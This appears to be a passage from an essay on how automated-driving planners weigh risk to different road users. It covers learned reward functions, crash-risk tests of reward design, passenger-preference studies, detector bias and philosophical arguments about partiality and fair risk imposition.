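Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich terms for total risk, equality and worst harm in a system that learns to drive by trial and error. Its training rewards progress and smooth driving and aims to keep the running total of the risk cost below a limit. They trained the system on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 when the system counted everyone's risk and 0.099 when it counted only its own. The average was 0.398 in a comparison system with no risk cost.

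The car's own risk was also lower when the planner counted everyone's risk, at 0.029 compared with 0.041 when it counted only the car's. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car. This was true for two of the three limits they tried, but with the loosest limit, the car's risk was lower when the planner counted only that risk. The results also varied greatly from scene to scene.

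The planner's designers chose to treat all road users equally in the risk cost, but note that weights could easily be added to protect pedestrians and cyclists. Their reward function already deducts more for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist (15 points) than for hitting a vehicle (10). Weights could also favour any other group the system can recognise.

### Ranks, claims and reasons

Some engineers rank the rules a car should follow, in a list they call a rulebook, rather than trading everything off in one sum. The planner first compares how badly each trajectory breaks the most important rule, and considers the next rule only if trajectories tie. Li and Okhrin mention a related planner that ranks road users instead of rules and reduces their risks in that order.

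Ranking gives absurd results if applied too literally. If minimising the cyclist's risk always comes before avoiding a scrape, the planner should give the cyclist all 2 metres of the gap and scrape along the parked car. Every extra centimetre makes the cyclist slightly safer, so paths at different distances never tie and the lower rule never applies. A rule that a car can fully satisfy works better. If the top rule is to leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres, every path that does so ties, and the planner can use lower rules to choose among them. A weight on the boss's car could then affect only the room beyond the cyclist's 1.5 metres.

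A drawback of ranking rules is that no gain under a lower rule can justify even a small breach of a higher one. Ranking also still requires value judgements, because someone must decide the order of the rules and the point at which each counts as satisfied.

Geisslinger and colleagues cite Evans and colleagues on the moral claims of different road users. In ethical valence theory, Evans and colleagues suppose that everyone affected by the car's behaviour has a claim to safety, and that the strength of this claim, or its valence, can vary. The car's task is to respond to these claims as well as it can, and how it balances its passengers' claims against those of people outside depends on the decision rule it uses. The theory can be used to represent several moral positions that people hold, so that others can judge whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable, but it does not establish which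 rule is morally correct.

Setting a claim's strength is much like setting a weight, but a designer who thinks in terms of claims is more likely to ask what justifies them. A cyclist has an obvious claim to extra care because a collision would hurt them more. The car owner's boss may have power over the owner, but that gives the boss no reason to expect more safety than a stranger. Nothing in the calculation would prevent a designer from assigning the boss a high valence anyway.

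A planner can also check a trajectory against the reasons of several people. Suryana and colleagues did this for an automated car behind a cyclist riding at 5 kilometres per hour on a road where overtaking is illegal. They considered four trajectories, one that stayed behind the cyclist and three that overtook with a small, medium or large gap. They scored each from the viewpoints of a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants room and does not like being followed.

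With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could suddenly make a different trajectory score highest. Suryana and colleagues say their method exposes such tensions and does not endorse breaking the law.

The smallest gap did best partly because they average each person's score over the whole trajectory, so many comfortable seconds can offset a brief, very close pass. The Munich planner would not dilute the close pass in this way, because it keeps the highest risk reached at any moment.

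Suryana and colleagues also multiply the total by a "balance" factor, which is meant to prevent a designer from ignoring anyone. It falls as the weights become more unequal and reaches zero if anyone's weight is zero. But any given set of weights produces the same factor for all four trajectories, so the factor can't change which one ranks first. A designer could give the cyclist a weight of 1%, and although every trajectory would score low, the car would still drive as if the cyclist hardly mattered.

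### Slowing down instead of moving over

The two-car example has so far assumed a fixed speed, so the automated car could lower one neighbour's risk only by raising the other's. Suppose it halves its speed and can therefore hold its line more precisely, so that the 0.2 metres in the contact formula becomes 0.15. Driving down the middle, it would touch each neighbour about 1.3 times in 1,000 passes instead of 6.7, an 81% reduction in risk for both. Slowing from 10 to 5 metres per second would add two seconds to a pass through a 20-metre gap.

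Slowing down protects the favoured car better than moving over, which still left it with 3.0 contacts. Slowing down also reduces the other car's contacts from 15.1 to 1.3. Any contact that remains is gentler, because a car at half the speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy.

The size of these gains depends on the assumed 0.15 metres, but they would still be gains with a different figure, as long as a slower car steers at least as accurately. A fivefold weight would also matter less at the lower speed. It would move the path 12 centimetres and add about 0.9 contacts per 1,000 passes, compared with 4.6 contacts at the higher speed.

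A planner will slow down rather than move over only if its candidates include slower trajectories and its cost function does not weight time too heavily. If a two-second delay counts for more than the collisions it would prevent, the car will keep its speed and move over. How a planner weighs time against risk can therefore matter more to both neighbours than how it weighs their risks against each other.

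A car that brakes suddenly can put the driver behind at risk, so it has to start slowing early and gently. In an emergency there may not be enough time to slow down, and the planner may have to divide the remaining risk among road users. On an ordinary street, the car can usually still slow down. The driver in the opening case slowed down for the boss's car and did not steer away from it, so the stranger's car was no worse off, though the driver didn't take the same few seconds of care around it.

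## How a driving program can pick up differential care from people

Designers can set how much care a driving program takes around different vehicles and people, but the program can also infer this from how people drive or what they say they prefer. It can then pick up any favouritism those people show, even if no designer intended it.

### Learning weights from drivers' choices

A program that learns to drive needs a reward function, a rule that gives better outcomes higher scores. Engineers can write one by hand or have the program infer it from people. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from recordings of people driving and searches for a reward function that scores their drives above the alternatives they passed up. In another, people compare two trajectories at a time and say which they prefer. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues,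 2021) notes that with either method, engineers have traditionally listed the considerations themselves and left the program to learn only how much weight to give each.

Learning from choices usually relies on a formula that links a person's choices to the scores. If trajectories $A$ and $B$ have rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that the person picks $A$ is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

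When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An option that leads by 1.4 points has about an 80% chance. The program adjusts its weights until these chances match the choices people made.

Suppose a driver often passes parked cars on narrow streets. Each time, the driver can squeeze past at once or wait two seconds for oncoming traffic to clear and then leave an extra half-metre. The driver waits beside 80 of 100 expensive cars but only 50 of 100 cheap ones. Suppose the driver's other choices show that each second of delay takes 0.7 points off an option's score, so a two-second wait takes off 1.4. Beside cheap cars, the driver chooses each option equally often, so the extra room must add 1.4 points to offset the wait. Beside expensive cars, the 80% rate implies that waiting scores 1.4 points higher than squeezing past, so the room must add 2.8. In effect, the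 program learns that half a metre is worth a two-second wait beside a cheap car and a four-second wait beside an expensive one.

If the wait is three seconds, the formula predicts that the driver will wait beside two-thirds of expensive cars and one-third of cheap ones. But a planner that always picks the highest-scoring action turns that tendency into a fixed rule, waiting beside every expensive car and squeezing past every cheap one.

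Leaving the type of car out of the inputs removes the difference in this example. The program then has only the driver's overall rate of waiting, 65%, and values the extra room at 2.9 seconds beside any car. But another input can stand in for the missing one. Suppose the street is an input, and 90% of the parked cars are expensive on one street and 10% on another. The driver will have waited 77% of the time on the first street and 53% on the second, so the program values the room at 3.7 seconds on the first and 2.2 on the second. If giving extra room requires a three-second wait, the program gives it to every car on the first street, including the cheap ones, and passes close to every car on the second.

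Knox and colleagues point out that a neural network could learn a reward function without engineers having to choose what it takes into account. That makes a stand-in harder to rule out, because if the network works from camera images, those images show the make, age and condition of every car in view, even if nobody listed them as inputs.

The recordings also don't contain the driver's reasons. The driver in the example may wait out of fear of a large repair bill, which the Hand rule would partly justify, or simply out of respect for wealth. Either motive would produce the same 80 waits out of 100, so the program would learn the same weight. The field studies of honking, following and yielding suggest that real recordings would contain some habits with no good reason, although none of the studies measured how much room drivers leave beside parked cars.

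### Learning from ratings and surveys

Engineers can also ask people how dangerous a situation feels. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 2,164 people short video clips of an automated car on a motorway, in situations such as another vehicle merging and then braking hard. Participants gave 141,628 ratings of the most dangerous moment in each clip. He and colleagues used these to estimate how the feeling of risk rose and fell during each event, and trained a neural network to predict it from the vehicles' movements.

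They checked the estimates against a separate simulator study, in which 25 people rated their risk continuously. Over nine events, the estimates typically differed from the continuous ratings by 0.29 points on a 0-to-10 scale. But all nine events involved a vehicle merging and braking, so the check is weaker evidence of the estimates' accuracy in other situations.

The network predicts risk from motion, so it cannot directly learn that people are more nervous beside a Mercedes. It has a different bias, because participants judged the risk from the position of someone using the automated car. A planner that minimised the predicted risk would avoid whatever frightens its passengers. Passing close to a cyclist may frighten them very little, even though the cyclist would be the one hurt.

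Surveys of the wider public could correct for that. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* builds a scoring rule from a model of people's choices and proposes a cycle of checks on it. Designers turn the public's preferences into rules of behaviour, and a separate governance stage tests those rules against legal and moral limits. This stage could exclude a preference for high-status people even if many respondents shared it. The next step in that work is to find out whether the public accepts the decisions the scoring rule produces.

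### The crash risk that a reward function accepts

A reward function can look sensible line by line and still favour reckless driving. Knox and colleagues devised a test that reveals this by comparing three possible trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. The test finds the chance of success, $p$, at which the reward function is indifferent between setting off and staying put:

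$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Here $G$ is the total reward for a trip. If the real chance of success is any higher than $p$, the function favours driving. For a route of length $L$, the distance driven per collision at that point is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) L$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the number of successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the half-trip before the crash.

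One of the programs they examined learned to cross junctions where its view could be blocked. Its reward function gave 1 point for getting across, deducted 10 for a collision and deducted 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passed. A successful four-second crossing therefore scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second time limit scores −1. Going and waiting have the same average score when the probability of crossing safely is $9.1/10.9$, or about 0.835, so going scores better than waiting even with a 16% chance of crashing. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so crashing halfway across at about that rate would mean one collision every 110 metres.

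Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on driving programs that learn by trial and error, and could run this comparison on nine of them. Seven of the nine reward functions failed before the indifference test because they scored a trip certain to end in a crash above staying parked. The junction program and a program for driving through crowds passed that first check. The crowd program's reward function scored driving with one collision every 1.02 kilometres the same as staying parked.

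Knox and colleagues used American crash records to judge what crash rate people accept. Society lets sober 16- and 17-year-olds drive but not drunk ones, so the acceptable rate should lie between the rates of those two groups. They estimate that drunk teenagers crash about once every 2,000 kilometres and sober ones about once every 75,000, assuming that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. By their estimate, even the strictest reward function would tolerate about 2,000 times as many crashes as drunk teenagers have over the same distance.

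The comparison is somewhat unfair to the programs, because the human figures include only collisions reported to the police, while a simulator records every contact. One of the programs was also built for a racing game. Neither point comes close to explaining a gap that large. The junction program's penalty for a collision would have to be almost seven million points, instead of 10, to require driving as safe as a sober teenager's.

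Low crash penalties can help a program learn to drive. A program crashes often early in training, and if it loses millions of points each time, it may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the program improves, until the penalty reaches a level that would be acceptable on a real road.

The same test can expose favouritism. Suppose the junction program deducted 50 points for hitting the boss's car and 10 for hitting any other. If run separately for each, the test would give one collision every 560 metres for the boss's car and one every 110 metres for any other. An inspector with access to the reward function could find the difference without watching the car drive. The test also works on a reward function that a program has learned from people. Knox and colleagues recommend it for that purpose because nobody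 has a correct reward function to compare the learned one with.

Some published reward functions already treat road users in ways few people would defend. The program for crowds deducted the same amount for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a fixed obstacle at the same speed. Another program deducted 100 points for hitting a pedestrian or a vehicle and 50 for hitting a tree or a pole.

Hand-written reward functions can also reflect their designers' habits. All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the program drove. If a team thought it natural for a car to keep extra distance from a limousine, nothing in that process would have prompted them to correct a program that did so.

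### Passengers often prefer a different driver

One argument for copying people is that passengers will feel most comfortable in a car that drives as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a second session, they rode as passengers through parts of it in four automated cars, one aggressive, one defensive, one with another student's style and one with their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that the students would not recognise their own driving.

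Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks, and on average the preferred style was more defensive. Yet on each task, 80 to 93% of the students chose the style they thought was closest to their own, though 46 to 67% failed to identify their own style.

The preference for caution was clear on only two of the tasks. On a task that involved changing lanes around a slow car, the students had left so much room that, on average, they preferred a more aggressive style than their own. One student who watched a replay of this cautious driving said the car left more room than they would have. The evidence is also weaker than the statistics make it appear, because the main test treats each student's ratings on four tasks as independent, although they come from the same 15 people.

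A larger study found that people differed in how they wanted an automated car to drive. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) built a system that describes a person's driving style with three numbers. They trained it on 30 people and tested it on another 24, who drove on a simulated two-lane highway and then rode in several automated cars. One car copied the participant's driving, and the others drove more aggressively or more cautiously than the copy. The copies matched participants' speed with 94% accuracy and their time gap to the vehicle ahead with 80%.

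More than 20% of the participants preferred the aggressive version to the copy, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one. Conscientious people tended to think better of the cautious car. Self-described fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive one as more competent and trustworthy. This conflicts with earlier findings that aggressive drivers want to be driven more gently. Schrum and colleagues present these links as exploratory, and some could be due to chance because the study had only 24 participants and made many comparisons.

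MAVERIC's inputs are speeds and distances, so it cannot learn directly that a driver crowds cheap cars, but speed could act as a stand-in. The system sets the following distance using the driver's three numbers and the speed of the vehicle ahead. If a driver tailgated old cars, and old cars were usually slower, the system could learn to follow all slow vehicles closely. An ordinary controller then keeps the gap within fixed safety limits. This would prevent the most dangerous tailgating, but the car could still leave some vehicles more room than others within those limits.

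*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) examined whether preferences change with the weather and traffic. The study used a moving simulator with a full car cabin and a digital copy of a German country road. Ten of the 42 participants stopped because of motion sickness. The other 32 each rode in a passive car, a sporty car, a car that kept strictly to the middle of its lane, and one that replayed the participant's own steering, in dry and rainy conditions. The computer controlled the speed even when participants steered, so the replay copied only their position on the road.

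Participants rated the passive car's comfort 8.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.1 for replays of their own steering and 5.8 for the sporty car. Rain made the sporty car less comfortable. They rated the replays slightly more relaxing in rain than in dry weather, perhaps because they had steered more carefully in the rain, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The passive car began to move aside when an oncoming truck was 80 metres away, and was about 22 centimetres further from it by the time they met. Oncoming trucks made participants less relaxed in the other three cars but hardly affected them in the passive one. The passive car also cornered and accelerated more gently, so the extra room may not be the only reason. Only 15% of participants clearly noticed that the cars reacted differently to oncoming traffic.

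If people can prefer a car for leaving room that they don't notice, as that last figure suggests, a program that learns from their preferences could also learn to leave more room beside expensive cars without anyone realising it. The truck result shows why engineers can't simply hide the type of vehicle from the planner. Passengers want extra room beside a truck, and its size and mass are sound reasons for it. The planner needs to distinguish a truck from a hatchback, but there is no physical reason for it to distinguish two hatchbacks by price.

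All three studies collected opinions only from passengers, not from cyclists or drivers in the next lane. They are good evidence against the idea that buyers want a faithful copy, but much weaker evidence about how a car should divide risk between its passengers and everyone else.

### Weighting road users by category

A designer can copy one feature of human driving and state it explicitly, instead of learning from individual drivers. *Empowering safer socially sensitive autonomous vehicles using human-plausible cognitive encoding* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) describes a planner that does this. The planner estimates the risk associated with each nearby road user separately, then weights those risks by category, a step called social concern. It combines the weighted risks into a single "behavioral belief" that guides how the car responds to everyone nearby together.

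Lu and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, the collection the Munich researchers also used. Overall risk fell by 26.3%, and risk to vulnerable road users by 22.9%. In the scenarios that ended in accidents, protection improved by 8.3% for the automated car, 17.6% for all road users and 51.7% for vulnerable ones. A news release from Lu's university, HKUST in Hong Kong, presents the 51.7% figure as a cut in potential harm to pedestrians and cyclists in general, without saying that it covers only the scenarios that ended in accidents.

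The planner seems to have reduced the risk to other road users too, rather than simply shifting risk onto them. Overall risk fell by a larger percentage than the risk to vulnerable road users, so if overall risk is the sum of everyone's risk, the risk to the others must have fallen by an even larger percentage. According to HKUST, the planner also completed its trips 13.9% faster, so the gains did not come from driving slowly everywhere. As with the Munich planner, though, these risks are simulated and depend on how well the model estimates them.

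The scheme's categories are based on how easily people get hurt, the least controversial reason for extra care. But the weights are adjustable, and one of the researchers, Yang Hai, told HKUST that this would let cars "drive like locals". The team is now building a large dataset of regional driving patterns and social expectations. Local custom might be to let pedestrians go first, and a car that learned this would be safer and easier to predict. In Las Vegas, local custom also included drivers stopping less often for black pedestrians. Whoever sets the weights from such data will have to decide which customs to leave out.

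### What a car would need to know about the boss

A program can accidentally pick up a general habit of taking more care around expensive cars, but it is unlikely to learn to favour one particular boss. Each month, a commuter might pass the boss's car a few times and other cars thousands of times. Unless the program can tell the boss's car from others of the same model, those few careful passes will barely affect what it learns. If those passes all happen in the office car park, it may learn to drive slowly there.

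To single out the boss's car, the program would need to identify it. Recognising the make and model from camera images would narrow the search, but strangers' cars of the same model would also match. A number plate identifies one vehicle, if the camera can read it from that angle and distance, but the program would still need to know whose plate it was. A phone's contact list seldom includes number plates, and a private car can't normally access the official registers that link plates to owners. The simplest solution would be for the owner to point out the boss's car once and for the program to store the plate.

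A license plate identifies a car, not the people inside it. The boss's teenage son might be driving, or the boss might be in a taxi. This doesn't matter if the aim is to protect the car's paintwork. But to avoid annoying the boss, the program would need to know where the boss is, for instance from a shared phone location. It would then be tracking a person to decide how much room to give a car.

A spoken instruction avoids most of this. Experimental planners already use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to turn a passenger's request for a gentler ride into settings for the car's controller. A request about the whole ride is fairly easy to carry out because it applies to everyone the car meets, as MAVERIC's shift towards caution does. A request such as "Be careful, that's my boss's car" is harder. The program has to work out which vehicle the passenger means and keep track of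 it as both cars move. It then has to turn "be careful" into something the planner can use, such as a higher weight, a minimum distance or a lower speed.

The choice among those three affects everybody else. In the earlier example of a car passing between two others, giving one car five times the weight at a fixed speed more than doubled the risk to the other, whereas halving the speed lowered the risk to both. A developer could therefore let the passenger's words affect the car's speed but not reduce the room it gives anyone else. The passenger would get most of what they wanted, and the trip would take a few seconds longer.

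When a passenger gives an instruction, the program can record what they said, which vehicle it took them to mean and how it changed its driving. A habit learned from thousands of recorded drives leaves no such record, so someone has to look for it.

### People the car detects late

A planner can give weight only to the road users it has detected. If its cameras miss a child, the cost function leaves the child out, no matter how much weight the designers gave to children. The child is then at greater risk than the road users the car has detected, although nobody chose that difference.

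Even a short delay in detecting a pedestrian can cause a collision. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If it detects a pedestrian 12 metres ahead and brakes at once, it stops with 2 metres to spare. If it detects the pedestrian half a second later, only 7 metres remain, and it hits them at about 5.5 metres per second, or 20 km/h.

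Researchers who tested published pedestrian detectors found that they missed children more often than adults, probably in part because children take up less of the image at any given distance. Some tests also found more misses for people with darker skin, while others found little difference. A detector also learns less about people who seldom appear in its training images. A higher miss rate in single images doesn't translate directly into crashes, because a car takes many images a second and may also have radar or laser sensors, but it is a reason to check whether the car detects some people later than others.

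To test for such a gap, engineers label the pedestrians in a set of images by group and compare how often the detector misses people in each group. They have to match the groups on distance, lighting and how much of each person is hidden, or the effect of the setting could be mistaken for a difference between groups. They also need enough people in the smaller group. If a detector misses 10% of 1,000 adults and 15% of 200 children, the difference is less than twice its standard error, the usual measure of how much such a figure varies by chance, so it could plausibly be a fluke. With 1,000 children and the same miss rates, the difference would be more than three times its standard error and very hard to dismiss as chance.

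Engineers can train the detector on more images of the people it misses, or penalise those misses more heavily during training. They can also have the car react to weaker evidence of a person, which reduces misses for everyone but causes more false alarms, and braking for a shadow puts the driver behind at risk. Sensors that measure distance or heat are less affected by skin tone and darkness, although a child is still a smaller target for them.

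Balancing misses against false alarms requires a value judgement. *What should AI see?* (2022) proposes using public opinion to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that mistaking some other moving object for a person counts as 1 unit of harm, and mistaking a person for some other moving object counts as 10. If the detector puts the chance that an object is a person at 20%, the expected harm is 0.8 if the car treats it as a person and 2 if it doesn't. The car should treat an object as a person whenever the chance is above about 9%. But the paper's categories put all people into one class, "human", so they leave no way to show extra concern for wheelchair users or people with impaired sight. The paper argues that behaving differently around such groups could help to correct existing inequalities in who gets hit.

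An engineer can test whether a planner has learned from drivers to take more care around expensive cars by running a simulated street twice, changing only whether the parked car is a new luxury model or an old cheap one of the same size, and comparing the planner's speed and clearance. If the two runs differ, the planner is responding to something other than the physical situation. Removing price from the planner's inputs may not fix this, because the street or the camera image can also indicate price. The engineer can instead retrain the planner on such pairs and penalise any difference in how it treats the two cars, without penalising it for treating a truck or a bicycle differently. Swapping the cars won't reveal whether the planner drives differently in different districts, so the engineer also has to test the same cars on a street in another district.

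## Whether favouring some road users can be fair

A paired simulation can show that a program favours some cars, but not whether this is wrong. That question is easier to approach by considering a human driver first. People favour their families and friends in much of what they do, and few of us would want them to stop. The driver who slowed down for the boss's car but not for the stranger's could say this was no different.

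### The case for partiality

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A strictly impartial theory might allow him to save her, but only after he had reasoned that she is his wife and that a man may save his wife in such situations. Williams thought this gave the man "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably hope that he would save her because it was her, without first considering whether he was allowed to. Williams argued that without such deep attachments, a person's life would have too little in it for anything to matter to them, including being impartial.

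In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, Samuel Scheffler holds that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly consists in treating the other person's needs, interests and desires as reasons to act that one would not otherwise have. Being a friend, for example, involves giving a friend's troubles more thought than a stranger's. His earlier lecture *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994) describes everyday morality as having two layers. We owe everyone certain things, such as not mistreating them and giving them limited help. We owe more, and often much more, to those close to us and to fellow members of important social groups.

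Morality may permit partiality or require it, a distinction Lange (2022) uses to organise a survey of the debate. A parent may pay for their own child's piano lessons instead of a stranger's, but must feed their own child. A driver who claims only that they were allowed to slow down for their boss has much less to prove than one who claims they were required to.

The boss fits these accounts badly, because a driver who slows down for fear of the boss is looking after their own interests. That isn't wrong, but it gives the boss no special claim. Kapur (1991), in *Why It Is Wrong to Be Always Guided by the Best*, separates friendships that people value chiefly for their usefulness from those they value chiefly for their own sake. Similarly, a driver who would stop slowing down once the boss retired values the job rather than the boss.

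Some bosses are friends, and others have earned gratitude. A boss who kept a driver's job open through a year of illness may well deserve something in return. But drivers can repay such a debt only with what is theirs to give, which includes three seconds of their own time but not half a metre of a cyclist's space.

A boss may also expect deference in the car park. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* lists the other person's expectations among the grounds philosophers have proposed for special duties. This ground would be weak here unless the driver had encouraged the expectation, for instance by promising to look after the boss's car.

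Even a real friendship justifies less on the road than Williams's example suggests. The husband in that example is choosing whom to rescue from a danger he did not create. A driver squeezing through a narrow gap creates the danger to everyone beside the car, and we owe it to strangers too not to harm them carelessly. Suppose instead that the husband is driving when his brakes fail, and he steers away from his wife and into a stranger who would otherwise have been safe. The wife lives and the stranger dies, as before, but many people who would praise the husband for the rescue would hesitate to approve of his swerving.

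### What strangers can ask for

Outsiders can object to any special duty by asking why others should get more just because they know the right person. Lange calls this the distributive objection. It is stronger in traffic than in most of life, because outsiders may be put at risk as well as miss out on a benefit. Nearly everyone on the road is also an outsider to nearly everyone else.

Strangers have not agreed to this risk, but requiring their agreement would stop all traffic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that if every risk needed the actual consent of everyone exposed to it, any resident could veto anyone else's driving. A strict right never to be put at risk would have the same result. Robert Nozick raised this problem in 1974 when he asked how small a probability of harm could still violate someone's rights.

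*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to avoid this problem. One is to set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. The other is to let people infringe the right as long as they owe compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems with both, and argues that the lack of a good account of the threshold is potentially fatal to the right. Yet few people would give up the activities in question. Burri (2022) observes in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* that we often expose innocent people to a risk of serious harm for trivial benefits, such as when we drive to a shop for ice cream.

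The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has a more promising answer, which the encyclopedia's entry on risk also sets out. On his view, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks to their health or property, but other considerations can override that right. One person may expose another to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because drivers put one another at risk and all benefit from driving.

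Favouritism between drivers could also be reciprocal and still leave everyone worse off. If everyone gave their own friends extra room at strangers' expense, everyone would sometimes be the friend and sometimes the stranger. In the earlier example of a car passing between two others, moving over prevented 3.7 contacts with the favoured car in every 1,000 passes but caused 8.4 more with the other car. If all drivers spent equal time in both positions, each would be hit more often than if nobody had favoured anyone. Such a system would be perfectly equitable but would fail Hansson's test, because it works to nobody's advantage.

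Favouring bosses is unfair. A manager with 200 staff would get extra room from 200 drivers, while the person who cleans the office would get it from none.

The test is less clear about what counts as an advantage. Even a badly biased traffic system might leave everyone better off than they would be without cars, since everyone needs food deliveries and ambulances. So whether a system passes the test depends largely on whether it is equitable, and people can disagree about what that means.

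There is also a practical argument for treating everyone alike, which people can accept without sharing a theory of justice. A pedestrian crossing works because it protects whoever is crossing, so they don't need to know who is driving or whom the driver likes. If drivers stopped only for people they respected, pedestrians would have to guess whether each car would stop, and some would guess wrong.

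### Paying with time or with someone else's safety

Most of what troubles people about favouritism on the road comes from shifting risk from one road user to another. A driver who moves half a metre away from the boss's car and towards a cyclist puts the cyclist at greater risk, and the cyclist can complain about that. The cyclist would have little to complain about if the driver slowed down instead, because the driver would bear the delay.

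The time a driver gives up is seldom entirely their own, though. If ten cars are queuing behind, a three-second favour delays their drivers by a total of 30 seconds, and one of them may lose patience and try to overtake. A van driver on a delivery round is using the company's time. These effects are small and spread over many people, like those of ordinary courtesy, but they grow if the favour becomes a habit on a busy street.

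Attention is harder to share out than time. The students in the driving simulator who concentrated on following a friend's car took less care around a pedestrian, even though they didn't have to divide space between the two. Similarly, a driver watching the gap beside their boss's car may miss a child on the other side. An automated car can monitor all its surroundings at once, so it could take extra care around one car with much less risk of neglecting others.

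### More than enough for some, or too little for others

Suppose the driver gives everybody the care they are entitled to, and gives the boss a little more. This is close to giving a present, and people may choose who gets their presents. It would be quite different if the stranger got less care than everyone is entitled to. So the moral question is whether the driver's ordinary care is good enough, regardless of what the boss gets.

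In the opening case, the driver's care around the second car may well not have been good enough. On the figures used earlier, slowing down takes three seconds and cuts the chance of a £500 scrape from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000. At £12 an hour, three seconds are worth a penny, while the reduction in risk is worth five pence. Under the Hand rule, the driver should therefore have slowed down beside both cars. Any owner could expect the care the driver took around the boss's car, and the mistake was to go through the second gap without braking.

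The same reversal applies to the pedestrians in Las Vegas. Drivers who stopped for the white volunteers were doing what the law required, not granting a favour, and those who failed to stop for the black volunteers were breaking the law.

A minimum standard of care can therefore justify giving some people extra care only if that minimum would be defensible when nobody got extra. Otherwise a designer could cut the standard clearance from 1.2 metres to 1 metre, restore the 20 centimetres for selected cars and call this a premium service. The selected cars would have no more room than before, and all the others would have less. Customers would see only the difference between the two clearances, so an inspector would need to know how the designer chose the lower one.

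### The vulnerable and the powerful

Giving a cyclist extra room and giving a boss extra room are both differential care, but only the first makes risk more equal. A cyclist is already in more danger than someone in a car, so the extra room narrows the gap. Two people in identical cars start with the same risk, so giving extra room to the one who is a boss creates a gap.

Hansson's idea of an equitable system supports care of the first kind. The encyclopedia entry adds that such a system may have to remove or compensate for the social inequalities that disease and disability cause. A wheelchair user who needs longer to cross a road would then be entitled to have every driver wait longer, not just the considerate ones.

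Responsibility for danger is another reason to favour people on foot. People in cars pose a serious risk to everyone around them, while pedestrians pose almost none. Where somebody must bear the risk, it seems fair for more of it to fall on those who create it and enjoy the convenience of travelling by car.

None of these reasons depends on whether a person is likeable, useful or important. A boss on a bicycle should get as much room as any other cyclist, and a driver may need to allow for a deaf boss not hearing a horn. Power might justify extra protection when it brings extra danger, as it does for a president who needs bodyguards. But the danger to a president comes from people who mean harm, and an office manager's car is no more likely than anyone else's to be scraped by accident.

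### When nobody is worse off

Equal treatment is hardest to defend when extra care for one road user leaves no other road user worse off. Suppose a driver on an empty street at night passes two parked cars, one belonging to the driver's boss and the other to a stranger. The driver passes both at a safe speed but slows a little more for the boss's. The stranger's car is as safe as it would have been without the favour.

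Suppose a driver takes enough care around a stranger but extra care around her boss. If inequality is bad in itself, she could improve matters by withdrawing the extra care, even though the boss would be slightly worse off and the stranger no better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it is a good reason to doubt that the driver has wronged the stranger. A rule against taking more care than necessary would also be hard to justify on safety grounds.

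But whether anybody is worse off depends on the comparison. A driver willing to add three seconds to a journey might prevent five pence worth of damage on average by using them beside the boss's car, or £1 worth of harm by using them outside a school, as in the earlier example of a child behind a reversing car. If the driver slows down only beside the boss's car, the child is no worse off than if the driver had hurried everywhere, but is worse off than if the driver had used the three seconds outside the school.

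People can also object to being ranked below others, even when it does them no practical harm. If a bus driver waited for passengers in suits but pulled away from those in overalls, the second group would have a complaint even if another bus came at once, because a service meant for the whole public would be treating them as less important. Most people would forgive a private motorist for similar favouritism, much as they accept that a host may pour better wine for an old friend. So the more a driver resembles a public service, the stronger the case for equal courtesy as well as equal safety.

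### When one program drives many cars

A driving program's habits affect everyone its cars meet, which is far more people than one motorist meets. Suppose a driver passes 50 cyclists a day and leaves them slightly too little room, which adds a one-in-100-million chance of hitting the cyclist on each pass. That driver would hit one extra cyclist about every 5,500 years, on average. If 100,000 automated cars had the same habit and each passed as many cyclists, they would hit about 18 extra cyclists every year.

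The reasons for partiality weaken at the same time. A husband who saves his wife acts from a relationship, but a software company has no relationship with its customers' spouses, friends or managers. An owner might still want the car to act as a moral proxy, a machine that decides on the owner's behalf. The owner's reasons for partiality would then apply to the car's decisions, but so would the limits on those reasons. Owners cannot authorise a car to endanger strangers in ways that would be impermissible for the owners themselves.

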